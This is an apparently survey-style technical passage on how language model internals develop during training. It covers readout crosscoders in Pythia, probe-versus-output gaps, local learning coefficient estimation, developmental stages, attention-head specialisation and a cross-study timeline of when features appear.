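The readout has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The model's score for token $v$, its logit, is the dot product of the last hidden state $h$ and that token's row $w_v$. Both change during training, so He and colleagues split the change in the logit between an earlier checkpoint A and a later checkpoint B into three parts:

$$\ell_v^{B} - \ell_v^{A} = (h^{B} - h^{A}) \cdot w_v^{A} \;+\; h^{A} \cdot (w_v^{B} - w_v^{A}) \;+\; (h^{B} - h^{A}) \cdot (w_v^{B} - w_v^{A})$$

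The first comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from the two changing together.

The same formula holds for the difference between two logits, which determines whether the model gives "are" or "is" the higher probability. As a made-up example, suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" an early checkpoint has the hidden state $(1, 2)$, and that its row for "are" minus its row for "is" equals $(1, -1)$. The product is −1, so "is" has the higher probability. At a later checkpoint the hidden state is $(3, 3)$ and the row difference is $(1, 0)$, so the product is 3 and "are" has the higher probability. Of the total change of 4, the hidden state contributes $(2, 1) \cdot (1, -1) = 1$, the readout contributes $(1, 2) \cdot (0, 1) = 2$, and the joint term contributes $(2, 1) \cdot (0, 1) = 1$. A grammar test would detect the change from "is" to "are" but would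 not separate these contributions.

### One dictionary for every row of the readout

In the parameter-trajectory crosscoding of He and colleagues, each training example is a vocabulary token's row of the output weights at 32 checkpoints, whereas an activation crosscoder learns from tokens in passages of text. The shared code, separate decoder vectors, gate and penalty work as in the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues.

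A latent now represents a group of tokens whose rows share a component. When the hidden state points along the latent's decoder vector, the logits of those tokens rise together, and the decoder norm determines how much. Before fitting, the researchers subtract the average row at each checkpoint. This doesn't change the model's predictions because it shifts every logit by the same amount.

The method needs the saved weights but no text. Pythia-160M's output weight matrix has just 50,304 rows, and the dictionary covers all of them. However, a word has the same row in every context, so the dictionary can't distinguish a river bank from a savings bank.

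| Model | Latents | Variance explained | Latents active per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 24,576 | 92.0% | 286 |
| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 86.1% | 517 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32,768 | 80.8% | 742 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32,768 | 85.3% | 558 |

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the dictionary for Pythia-160M has 1.21 billion weights, nearly as many as the 1.24 billion numbers in the rows it reconstructs. The researchers also fitted it to every row, so they had no unseen tokens to test it on. They tested a smaller dictionary on eight checkpoints it hadn't seen, by interpolating between the decoders of neighbouring checkpoints, and it did almost as well as on the checkpoints it was fitted to. But the earliest of the eight is step 10,000, long after the changes that matter most here.

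Another test is to make predictions with the reconstructed readout. At the end of training, this raised the loss by 0.23 nats in Pythia-1B and 0.35 nats in Pythia-6.9B, and the most likely next token stayed the same about 70% of the time in both models. For Pythia-160M, using a dictionary of 8,192 latents raised the loss by 3.76 nats, even though the dictionary explains 78% of the variance.

### A reorganisation early in training

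To find when the readout changes most, He and colleagues calculated six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including how much decoder norms change, how far decoder vectors rotate and how many latents drop out of the strongest group. They summed each measure over a window in which the step number roughly triples, rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1, and took their geometric mean. This score is high only if all six totals are high. If five were 0.9 and one were 0.01, the geometric mean would be 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.75.

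In all three Pythia models, the score was highest for the window from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of training. To test whether the six measures coincide more than chance would allow, the researchers shifted each one in time by a different random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning. This preserved each measure's peaks but made any alignment between them accidental. None of 200 such trials matched the real score for Pythia-160M or Pythia-1B (p = 0.005, the lowest value possible with 200 trials). The result was weaker for Pythia-6.9B (p = 0.04). For OLMo-2-7B, the best window ran from step 9,000 to 28,000, or 1% to 3% of its main training stage, but its score was not significantly higher than chance (p = 0.12).

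The window is robust to the dictionary settings, since 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries with different sizes, penalties and random seeds gave the same one. However, all 21 come from only three training runs with the same data and schedule. The p-values are also easy to overrate, because several of the measures depend on the same decoder norms and would tend to peak together anyway. The random shifts remove that dependence.

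The largest change comes slightly earlier when measured without a dictionary. The main directions of the raw readout moved most at checkpoint pairs ending at step 256 in the two smaller Pythia models and step 512 in the largest. At most 2% of the dictionary latents peak inside the window. Many peak between steps 16 and 128 and fade during the window. The share of latents that fade early depends heavily on the settings. For Pythia-160M with 8,192 latents, it fell from 46% to 7% as the researchers strengthened the penalty.

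### Word categories in the readout

The dictionary shows when the readout changes but not what its rows come to represent. To find out, He and colleagues applied linear probes to the rows. WordNet, a lexical database of English, sorts words into broad categories such as nouns for animals, and 35 of these contain at least 20 suitable Pythia tokens. For each category, the researchers trained a probe on two thirds of the rows to separate its tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, then measured its balanced accuracy on the remaining third. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on members and non-members, so guessing scores 0.5 even though members are rare.

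In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy rose from 0.499 in the untrained model to 0.874 at the end of training. The researchers call a category decodable once its accuracy is at least 0.55, and at least 0.05 above its starting value, at three checkpoints in a row. Nineteen categories became decodable at step 256, and all 35 were decodable by step 1,000.

A probe could succeed without any information about meaning. If animal names are rare, for example, a probe that detects rare tokens will find many of them. The researchers used three controls for this:

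- a probe that sees only properties such as the token's frequency, length and spacing;
- random sets of tokens matched to each category on those properties;
- category labels shuffled among tokens with similar properties.

By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories beat at least 95% of both the random sets and the shuffled labels, and by step 1,000 all of them did. The median accuracy of the readout probes also exceeded that of the first control from step 512 on. Onsets dated to step 256 are therefore less certain than later ones.

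The researchers also corrected a leak between the training and test sets. "Dog" and "dog" are separate tokens, and 37% of the category members in the test set had a variant like this in the training set. When the researchers kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the final median fell to 0.841 and the timing hardly changed. One category, nouns for relations, never rose above chance. In Pythia-1B, the median category became decodable at step 512, but they didn't run the three controls on that model.

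In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) had already found early organisation in larger models by another method. They examined the readouts and input embeddings of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. Input embeddings are the vectors with which a model begins processing each token. For each checkpoint, they calculated the distances between pairs of word vectors and correlated them with human ratings of word similarity. The correlation came close to its final value within 10,000 steps, or 7% of Pythia's run. In Pythia, the correlations with grammatical classes, such as part of speech, mostly peaked at around 15% of training and then settled at a lower level.

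Both dates are later than He and colleagues' window, but the two methods measure different things. A probe only has to find a boundary between one category and everything else, while the correlation depends on the distances between many pairs of words. A category could become decodable long before those distances stop changing.

Papadimitriou and Prince also found that the vectors keep moving after these correlations level off. From step 20,000 on, the pairs of words whose vectors drew closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "neutrino" and "neutrinos". Common words settled first, but only the 100 most frequent words lost all trace of their random starting positions. The study can't separate the effect of frequency from that of grammatical function, whereas He and colleagues' controls at least match tokens on frequency.

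He, Shen and colleagues didn't analyse input embeddings, but their public release, *Parameter-trajectory crosscoders for vocabulary readout evolution* (2026), includes dictionaries for those of Pythia-160M. Researchers could use these dictionaries to check whether the input embeddings reorganise in the same window.

### What a probe can read and what the model outputs

He et al. call information available when a linear probe can decode it from the hidden state, and natively expressed when the model's own readout ranks the correct answer higher. Their readout swap combines the hidden state from one checkpoint with the readout from another. In the made-up example, the early state $(1, 2)$ scores −1 with its own readout and $(1, 2) \cdot (1, 0) = 1$ with the later one. The higher-ranked word changes from "is" to "are" although the hidden state is the same.

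For subject-verb agreement, the probe classifies the subject as singular or plural. The researchers tested it only on nouns it hadn't been trained on, so it couldn't succeed by memorising that "keys" is plural. The table compares its accuracy with that of the model's own readout and of the best readout from another checkpoint, excluding the final one. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

| Model and task | Probe, untrained model | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
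|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-6.9B, same sentences | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-6.9B, "himself" or "herself" | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

At step 512 the probe identifies the subject's number almost perfectly, while the model does no better than guessing. This gap does not appear on every task. In the last row, the probe and the model improve together. For the simple sentences, the probe's lead is short, because the model's accuracy has already risen by step 1,000, the next checkpoint tested. The researchers also tested indirect object identification and number comparison, but the probe already scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on the untrained model, so an early gap on those tasks is weak evidence of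 learning.

A slow readout can't fully explain the gap for agreement, because none of the other readouts in the test could extract the subject's number from the step-512 states either. The information was present, but in a direction that none of the readouts used, so the hidden states probably had to change too before the model could express it.

Ordinary next-token prediction provides evidence that the readout itself lags. The researchers took hidden states from Pythia-1B on Wikipedia text in nine languages and replaced the original readout with the one from step 1,000. This lowered the loss by 1.50 nats for states from step 256 and by 0.15 for states from step 512. But only 2.3% of the test tokens were in English, the language Pythia mostly learned from. On the English text, the best swap lowered the loss by only about 0.05 nats at both steps, and the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73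 for states from step 256. The lag is therefore large mainly in languages that Pythia rarely saw.

The lead example in He et al. is a real version of the "keys" sentence. A hidden state from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B gives "is" the higher score under the step-1,000 readout and "are" the higher score under the final one. Across 320 such sentences, the final readout raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. But accuracy fell to 0.566 when the researchers first rotated the final readout to line up as closely as possible with the step-1,000 readout. The gain therefore depends on how the whole readout is oriented relative to the hidden states, and doesn't show that the final rows for "is" and "are" are better in themselves.

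The dictionary shows which parts of the final readout produce this preference. With the reconstructed final readout, accuracy on held-out agreement sentences was 0.900. Removing eight latents lowered it to 0.487, and keeping only those eight raised it to 0.938. Removing eight comparable random latents did not cause a similar drop. The same procedure found no small group of latents responsible for indirect object identification.

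### Training the readout faster or slower

Swaps don't show whether the speed at which the readout learns affects when it develops. To test this, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million weights each. All four started from the same random weights and read the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's training data in the same order, which took 4,769 steps. Three runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of normal, normal, or four times normal. The fourth used the normal rate but halved Pythia's warmup from 1,430 to 715 steps. The researchers trained each model once and fitted three dictionaries to 16 of its checkpoints.

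For the first of the three dictionaries, the table shows the step at which the median latent's decoder norm peaked, the checkpoint at which norms had changed most since the previous one, and the share of latents that He et al. classed as persistent because they stayed strong throughout.

| Run | Median peak | Largest change in norms | Persistent latents | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
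| Quarter rate | Step 128 | Step 2,048 | 88% | 3.405 |
| Normal rate | Step 64 | Step 1,024 | 40% | 3.381 |
| Normal rate, half warmup | Step 64 | Step 1,024 | 1% | 3.350 |
| Four times the rate | Step 32 | Step 512 | 0.3% | 3.369 |

Readouts that learned faster developed earlier. At step 128, the fastest run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's and 2.08 below the slowest run's, but the final losses were within 0.06 nats of one another. Comparing the recipes at step 128 would therefore have greatly overstated the difference in their final losses.

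A faster readout also closed the gap between availability and expression sooner. The researchers measured this gap using token frequency instead of grammar. They tested whether a probe could tell which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, and compared this with the class of the model's own prediction. The gap closed by step 1,024 in three runs and by step 2,048 in the slowest. In the slowest run, decoding the step-256 hidden states with the step-512 readout lowered the loss by 0.91 nats, and the gain remained after the rotation that had removed the advantage in the "keys" example. In the fastest run, every hidden state had the lowest loss with the readout from its own step.

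He and colleagues conclude that halving the warmup doesn't change the timing, but a rough calculation suggests that their checkpoints were too far apart to show it. During warmup the learning rate is proportional to the step number, so its running total grows with the square of the step number. At four times the rate, the total reaches any given value in half as many steps, which matches the median peaks in the table. Halving the warmup doubles the rate at each early step, so the total should reach the same value at about step 45 instead of step 64, but the nearest checkpoints are at steps 32 and 64. Halving the warmup did reduce the share of persistent latents from 40% to 1%, and at step 512 the gap in the frequency test was smaller than in the fastest run.

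The experiment has only one run per setting, so it can't show how much the results would vary by chance. The readout contains about 42% of the weights in these small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. Changing that rate also changes the hidden states during training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the readout as a swap does.

### Dates taken from outputs

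A model may start to give correct answers because a feature has just formed, or because the readout has just learned to use an existing one. Bayazit and colleagues' results on Pythia-1B are open to both explanations, because their indirect effects depend on the readout at each checkpoint. Their latent for regular plural nouns gains its effect only between steps 512 and 2,000. In He and colleagues' tests of the same model, a probe could already identify the subject's number at step 512, while the outputs were at chance. The latent may therefore have formed by then without yet affecting the choice of verb. Its decoder norm at step 512 would help settle this, because the norm is learned from the activations and doesn't depend on the readout.

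The decoder norms of Ge and colleagues and the progress measure of Xu and colleagues avoid the problem for the same reason. Output-based dates are least reliable in the first 1% or so of training. After that, a checkpoint's hidden states generally work best with its own readout or a neighbouring checkpoint's. But on some tasks the outputs remain less accurate than a probe throughout training. At the end of training, Pythia-6.9B chooses the right verb in 75% of sentences like "The author that admires the senators", while a probe identifies the subject's number in nearly all of them.

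## Developmental stages measured from the loss landscape

Researchers can use the loss landscape to detect changes during training without deciding in advance what kind of change to look for, as they must with a dictionary, a probe or a grammar test. The landscape is the loss as a function of all the model's weights, and training moves the weights towards lower loss. At a given point in training, the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much freedom the weights have to change without raising the loss. Researchers call a landscape with a lot of this freedom degenerate, and more degeneracy means a lower LLC.

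### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

If a model has a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the weights with a loss of at most $\epsilon$ lie between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, an interval of width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^4$ instead, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrows the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. The local learning coefficient is the exponent of $\epsilon$, which is 1/2 for the first loss and 1/4 for the second. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes 0 to the coefficient.

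With many weights, the interval becomes a volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient $\lambda$ by how the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as $\epsilon$ approaches 0:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)^{m-1}$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a positive integer. When $m$ is 1, the last factor disappears. If the weights affect the loss separately, their contributions to the coefficient add up. For example, a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has a coefficient of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. If all $d$ weights contribute squared terms, the coefficient is $d/2$.

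The local learning coefficient is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance $\epsilon$ halves, so it works as a measure of complexity. It doesn't measure how steep the landscape is. The loss $100w^2$ stays below $\epsilon$ on a narrower interval than $w^2$ does, but the widths of both intervals scale as $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the coefficient is the same.

The complexity measured by the local learning coefficient is relative to the network. Lau and colleagues give the example of a one-weight model that computes $w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is a simple function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 when the model has learned the simple function and 1/16 when it has learned the table. They doubt that real networks behave this way, but a low coefficient means only that a solution is easy for that particular network to represent.

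### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by starting at a checkpoint's weights $w^*$, wandering through nearby weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big), \qquad p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

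$L_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, $\beta$ is normally $1/\log n$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of a pull back towards $w^*$. The distribution $p$ gives more probability to weights with a low loss. Each step of the sampler combines a small gradient step, the pull and random noise.

The one-weight model shows why this works. Without the pull, a loss of $w^2$ makes $p$ a bell curve with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. The average loss equals that variance, so multiplying it by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. The same calculation for $w^4$ gives 1/4.

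Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function such as ReLU, because theory gives the correct answer for them. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. Theory gives no such answer for transformers, so researchers compare estimates with one another instead of trusting their absolute values.

The theory also assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true mid-training. If the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the starting point, the estimate can be negative. A stronger pull toward the starting point prevents this but distorts the result. Suppose $n\beta = 50$ and $\gamma = 100$. For a loss of $w^2$, the variance is $1/(2 \times 50 + 100)$, so the estimate is 50/200 = 0.25, which is the correct value for a fourth power. For a loss of $100w^2$, the estimate is 0.495.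 Under a strong pull, the estimate therefore depends on the steepness of the loss, unlike the true coefficient.

According to Lau and colleagues, sampler steps that are too small or too few lead to underestimates, and steps that are too large lead to overestimates or numerical failure. They advise running the sampler until the loss stops rising and discarding the samples drawn before that point. Researchers often adjust the settings by hand for each case. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed three combinations of settings for four experiments, with step sizes that differed by a factor of six.

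### The coefficient where the features are known

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues allows a direct comparison between the coefficient and the features. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* studies a version with six features and two hidden dimensions, in which only one feature is active at a time. It has 18 parameters, with a two-coordinate vector and a bias for each feature.

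When the arrows for five features form a pentagon and the network doesn't represent the sixth, four of the 18 directions are free, meaning that small moves along them don't change the loss. One rotates all the arrows together, and the other three change the sixth feature's two coordinates and its bias. The remaining 14 directions each contribute 1/2, so the coefficient is 7. When all six arrows form a hexagon, only the rotation is free, so the coefficient is 17/2 = 8.5, or 1.5 higher.

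However, another arrangement has the same coefficient as the hexagon. The network can keep the pentagon and set the sixth bias to 1/12, the average value of the missing feature:

| Arrangement | Features represented | Loss | True coefficient | Estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon with an average guess for the sixth | 5 | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
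| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

A rise of 1.5 can thus mean either that the network has gained a feature or only that it makes a better constant guess. The estimates are also all too high, by 0.5 to 1.4. The researchers chose the step size by hand for each group of arrangements and discarded any sampling run that spent more than 5% of its steps below the starting loss. With the same settings for every group, some high-loss arrangements had negative estimates, although the estimates were still in the right order.

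During training, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated coefficient jumped at each drop. The study calls this pattern "opposing staircases". Its example runs started close to an arrangement with four features, which made the high-loss arrangements easier to observe. These runs therefore don't show how often the staircases appear when training starts from random weights.

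The study explains the pattern with Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of choosing one. After $n$ examples, the most probable region is roughly the one with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the region's loss. With few examples a low coefficient can compensate for a high loss, but as $n$ grows the loss matters more. For the toy network, the theory predicts a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and sampling showed it between 600 and 700. Yet the researchers never saw ordinary training make that switch. The formula can indicate which arrangement is favoured, but not whether gradient descent will reach it.

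### Five stages in a small language model

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) uses the coefficient to divide a language model's training into stages. The model has about 3 million weights and was trained on part of the Pile. Its two layers contain only attention heads, which move information from one token to another.

They estimated the coefficient at each checkpoint, smoothed the curve and looked for plateaus, the points where the coefficient briefly stops changing relative to the logarithm of the step number. Each plateau marks a boundary between two stages. Only then did they examine the model's outputs and attention heads to find out what had changed in each stage:

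| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Predictions approach bigram frequencies |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | The model learns common sequences of three and four tokens and begins to use their positions |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop in the first layer |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads develop in the second layer, and the model makes better use of earlier text |
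| LM5 | 17,000 to the end | Nothing significant found |

At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were only 0.3 nats from the best possible match to bigram frequencies. The order of the stages agrees with the order in which Ge and colleagues found previous-token and induction features in Pythia. It also fits their claim that models learn simple statistics first, although dividing training into two phases would hide LM2, a further stage of statistical learning. The step numbers aren't comparable with Pythia's because the models and the amount of text per step differ.

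The boundaries are good evidence of a link between the loss landscape and what the model learns, but the test was lenient. The five stages cover the whole run, so any change had to fall into one of them. Changes that begin or end near a boundary are more convincing. For example, the match to bigram frequencies was closest around the end of LM1. Other changes crossed the boundaries. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. Hoogland and colleagues report similar stages in runs with other random seeds.

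The coefficient fell during LM3. The theory doesn't explain this, since both the staircase pattern and the Bayesian formula suggest it should rise as the loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads might be the cause. They saw larger decreases in a transformer with about 50,000 weights that they trained to solve linear regression problems. Many weights in its final normalisation step, which rescales the activation before the output, went to zero. The output then depended on only a few dimensions of the activation, so changes to many other weights no longer affected the loss. The decrease here probably reflects parts of the network going out of use.

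The strong pull is also a concern because, with $n\beta \approx 22$ and $\gamma$ of at least 100 for the language model, some of the curve's shape could come from steepness. However, standard measures of steepness showed no clear boundaries in the regression model, which is evidence against steepness being the whole explanation.

Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce visible plateaus. If thousands of features form at different times, as they seem to in Pythia, their effects on the coefficient would be hard to tell apart.

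### The coefficient of a single attention head

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured the local learning coefficient of one model component at a time. They let the sampler vary only the weights of a single attention head and kept all other weights fixed. They could also replace the training text with another kind of text, such as code, to measure how much that head's weights matter for that kind of text.

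This method produced a curve for each of the 16 heads of the same language model, and the curves started out similar and then diverged. The researchers classified each head by its behaviour as a previous-token head, a current-token head, an induction head or a multigram head. Multigram heads help to predict common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent, such as an opening and a closing bracket. Automatic clustering of the curves, without access to these labels, produced the same groups. This is a small test, but it shows that heads with different functions develop differently.

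At the end of training, the second-layer heads with higher coefficients had memorised more multigrams, while those with lower coefficients performed simple operations such as matching brackets or continuing a repeated sequence.

The model's two induction heads had almost equal coefficients on ordinary training text, but on code one head's coefficient was much higher. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then removed each head in turn and read the passages where the loss rose most. As predicted, the passages for the head with the higher coefficient contained more punctuation and special characters.

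Some existing heads also changed function during training. The researchers generated text with a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams, and used it to estimate how much each head's weights still mattered for such patterns. For the multigram heads in the first layer, this coefficient began to fall in LM3. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads were giving up simple multigrams to help the second layer with longer ones. Removing one of these heads at step 8,500 harmed the prediction of one set of multigrams, while removing it at the end of training mainly harmed bracket matching. A further experiment found that a second-layer head came to depend on the first-layer heads for nested brackets. A dictionary might have shown the same process as some features disappearing and others growing.

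Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their estimates of each head's coefficient are accurate, but they have reason to think the estimates rank the heads correctly. Most of their conclusions depend only on this ranking.

### Susceptibilities

The refined coefficient still describes a head with one number per dataset. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, developed a measure that works for individual tokens. It shows how a head would respond if the training data contained slightly more of a given pattern. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, and a token $y$ after the context $x$, this susceptibility is

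$$\chi^{C}_{(x,y)} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; \ell_{(x,y)} - L\big)$$

The sampler draws nearby settings of the weights. Here $\phi_C$ is the rise in the overall loss $L$ when only the component's weights change, and $\ell_{(x,y)}$ is the loss on the chosen token. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

In a made-up example, three small changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on one token by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The token's loss rises more than average by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The covariance between this excess and the rise in overall loss is about 0.007, so the susceptibility is about −0.007. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, because changes that damage the head also damage that prediction. Baker and colleagues call this expression. A positive value suggests suppression,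 meaning that the head makes the token harder to predict. In their model, some heads had positive values on repeated sequences, which suggests that they counteract the induction heads.

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for every head in the same type of model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They report that the main patterns, found with principal component analysis, separate the induction heads from the multigram heads. But in the second layer, a single pattern accounts for 99.1% of the variation after rescaling, so the eight heads respond to tokens in almost perfect proportion, in the same or the opposite direction. Their different functions must therefore show up either in the direction of the response or in the remaining 0.9%, where sampling noise would matter more.

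Every token in its context has a list of susceptibilities, one for each component, and tokens with similar lists form clusters. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clustered 780,000 tokens this way in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters. Some contain words that begin a sentence, and others contain mathematical notation or code-like syntax. The study compared the clusters with the latents of sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M and found matches for 259 of them, though the matches weren't one-to-one.

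The matches are encouraging because susceptibilities are computed from how the loss responds to changes in the weights, not from the activations. But the clusters and the latents come from models of different sizes, so a match shows that both methods pick out similar patterns in text, not that they detect the same structure in one network. An unmatched cluster could mean that Pythia-70M represents the pattern differently, that its autoencoder missed it, or that the cluster doesn't correspond to a feature. Fitting an autoencoder to Pythia-14M would remove the first possibility. The match rate should also be compared with the rate for random groups of tokens, since a large dictionary offers many chances for a coincidental match.

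### Using both on one training run

The coefficient can show when an unexpected change happened, but not what changed. Hoogland and colleagues needed separate tests to interpret four of their stages and couldn't interpret the fifth. In the toy network, even an exact coefficient couldn't distinguish a sixth feature from a better guess. A dictionary produces readable latents, but its results depend on the choice of checkpoints and on whether each latent corresponds to a real feature. Landscape measures could help with both problems. A boundary in the coefficient would show where to space checkpoints closely, and a change in a component's coefficient when a latent appears would be independent evidence that something in the model had changed.

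Ge and colleagues tracked features in different models from the ones in which Hoogland and colleagues measured stages, so comparing when the two occur requires measuring both on one training run. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, and a plateau there could go unnoticed. The Mistral project's GPT-2 models are a better choice because their early checkpoints are closely spaced.

The dictionary's checkpoints should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If they were clustered around the boundaries, more of the dictionary's latents would go to those periods, and features would seem to appear there because of the design. For a dictionary trained on the output of layer 6, the matching coefficient is the one for the weights up to that layer, because only those weights produce the activations. Researchers could then count the latents that appear between neighbouring checkpoints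 and test whether the counts peak near the boundaries. Shifting one curve in time by random amounts, as He and colleagues did for their measures of the readout, would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

A stricter test would track individual features. For each latent, researchers could collect the passages on which it is active and estimate the coefficient of the same layers on those passages at every checkpoint. If the feature really forms at step 1,000, the coefficient on its passages should change around then, and by more than the coefficient on random passages. If a latent disappears while the coefficient on its passages stays the same, another latent may simply represent the concept now. An unchanged coefficient would be weaker evidence, since different arrangements of features can have equal coefficients. Researchers would also have to repeat the whole analysis with several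 sampler settings and dictionary seeds, and keep only the boundaries and features that appear each time.

The sampling takes a lot of computation. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 samplers for 200 steps at each checkpoint, which took about 200 hours on one A100 processor for a model with 3 million weights. Their additional runs used fewer samplers and took only about two hours each on a TPU, Google's machine learning processor. Given those shorter runs, a first attempt on the smaller Mistral model looks feasible, although it has about 40 times as many weights.

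## The order in which features appear, compared across studies

Every Pythia model trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so dates given in steps in one Pythia study can be compared with dates given in tokens in another. At this rate, 128 million tokens is about step 64, 1 billion about step 500 and 4 billion about step 2,000. Step 1,000, where Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form, comes after 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the run.

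The studies used models of different sizes, but this probably matters little. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested Pythia models on four simple tasks and identified the attention heads that each task relies on at each checkpoint. Models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights developed the same kinds of heads after similar numbers of tokens. Performance matched less closely on one task, indirect object identification, which the two largest Pythia models learned about as slowly as Pythia-160M.

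The table lists these dates in order and includes the preprint on persistent latents, *Features have life history. And we should care* by Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026).

| Study | Pythia model | What it dates | Steps | Tokens (billions) | Gap between checkpoints (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stecher and colleagues | 160M, 410M | Fastest turnover of latents | Before 1,000 | Under 2 | 1,000 |
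| He and colleagues | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | Reorganisation of the readout | 512 to 1,600 | 1 to 3.4 | 488 to 1,000 |
| Bayazit and colleagues | 1B | Latents for regular plurals start to affect verb choice | 512 to 2,000 | 1 to 4 | 1,488 |
| Ge and colleagues | 160M, 6.9B | Most emergent latents begin to grow | About 1,000 | 2 | 488 to 1,000 |
| Tigges and colleagues | 70M to 2.8B | Induction heads | Soon after 950 | 2 | 488 to 1,000 |
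| Ge and colleagues | 6.9B | Previous-token latents | 1,000 to 5,000 | 2 to 10 | 1,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | 410M | Examples of concept-level latents forming | 5,000 to 11,000 | 10 to 23 | 1,000 |
| Sawmya and colleagues | 12B | Latents for academic subjects | 5,000 to 40,000 | 10 to 84 | 4,000 to 10,000 |
| Ge and colleagues | 6.9B | Induction and context-sensitive latents | Mostly 10,000 to 100,000 | 21 to 210 | 5,000 to 14,000 |

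Between steps 512 and 2,000, the readout reorganises, plural latents begin to matter, induction heads form and most latents start to grow. Pythia has only one checkpoint between those steps, at step 1,000, so the studies can't show which of these changes comes first.

### How well the evidence supports each step

The studies agree on a rough order. Single-token detectors come first, then previous-token and grammatical features, then induction and features that depend on broader context.

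There is good evidence that single-token detectors appear early in Pythia, but we can infer little about learning from this because many of them exist before training. Stecher and colleagues also found that about a third of the latents that eventually persisted were already weakly active at step 0. In Inaba and colleagues' bilingual models, by contrast, clear single-word detectors appeared after a period of incoherent latents. This order may be a better guide to what training itself adds first.

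Previous-token and grammatical features both appear in the first few thousand steps. Two methods agree on this timing for grammatical features. Plural latents start to influence verbs between steps 512 and 2,000, and by step 512 a probe can tell from the hidden state whether a subject is singular or plural. However, no study in the table dates both kinds of feature with the same dictionary, so their relative order is unknown.

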